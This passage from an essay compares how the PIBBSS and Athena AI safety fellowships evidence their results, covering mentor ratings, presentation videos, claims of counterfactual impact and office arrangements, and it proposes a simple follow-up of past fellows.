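PIBBSS, which brings researchers from other disciplines into AI safety, surveyed both mentors and fellows for a retrospective on its summer fellowship of June to September 2024. It reported that six of eight mentors rated the outcomes at seven out of ten or higher. One mentor called a fellow's work "a 70th percentile paper" in mechanistic interpretability, which is more believable than unqualified praise because it places the paper above most others in its area but well below the best. Athena had 12 mentors, and Short could have asked them for the same kind of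 rating.

PIBBSS also included videos of every fellow's presentation, so readers can judge the research for themselves. This is more informative than showing two good projects, which can make almost any program look successful.

However, PIBBSS's evidence of counterfactual value was not much stronger than Athena's. PIBBSS described a fellow who had moved to a research agenda that fitted his interests and expertise, and called this a significant counterfactual impact because it "may not have otherwise happened". Alonso used almost the same phrase about Athena. PIBBSS gave more detail about the person and his plans, which makes its claim easier to assess, but the claim is still the organizers' guess about what he would have done otherwise.

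PIBBSS fellows particularly valued working at LISA, a shared office for AI safety researchers in London, and one called it "definitely an improvement" over working from home. Athena's fellows worked remotely for all but one week. A survey of the 13 fellows could easily have shown whether they missed having an office.

Short could still do a follow-up. The first fellows finished in the spring of 2024, so she could ask what they have done in the more than two years since, compared with the five months MATS allowed. With so few fellows, she could skip elaborate statistics and list on one page what each worked on, what she published and what job she has now. Fellows could choose to stay anonymous.
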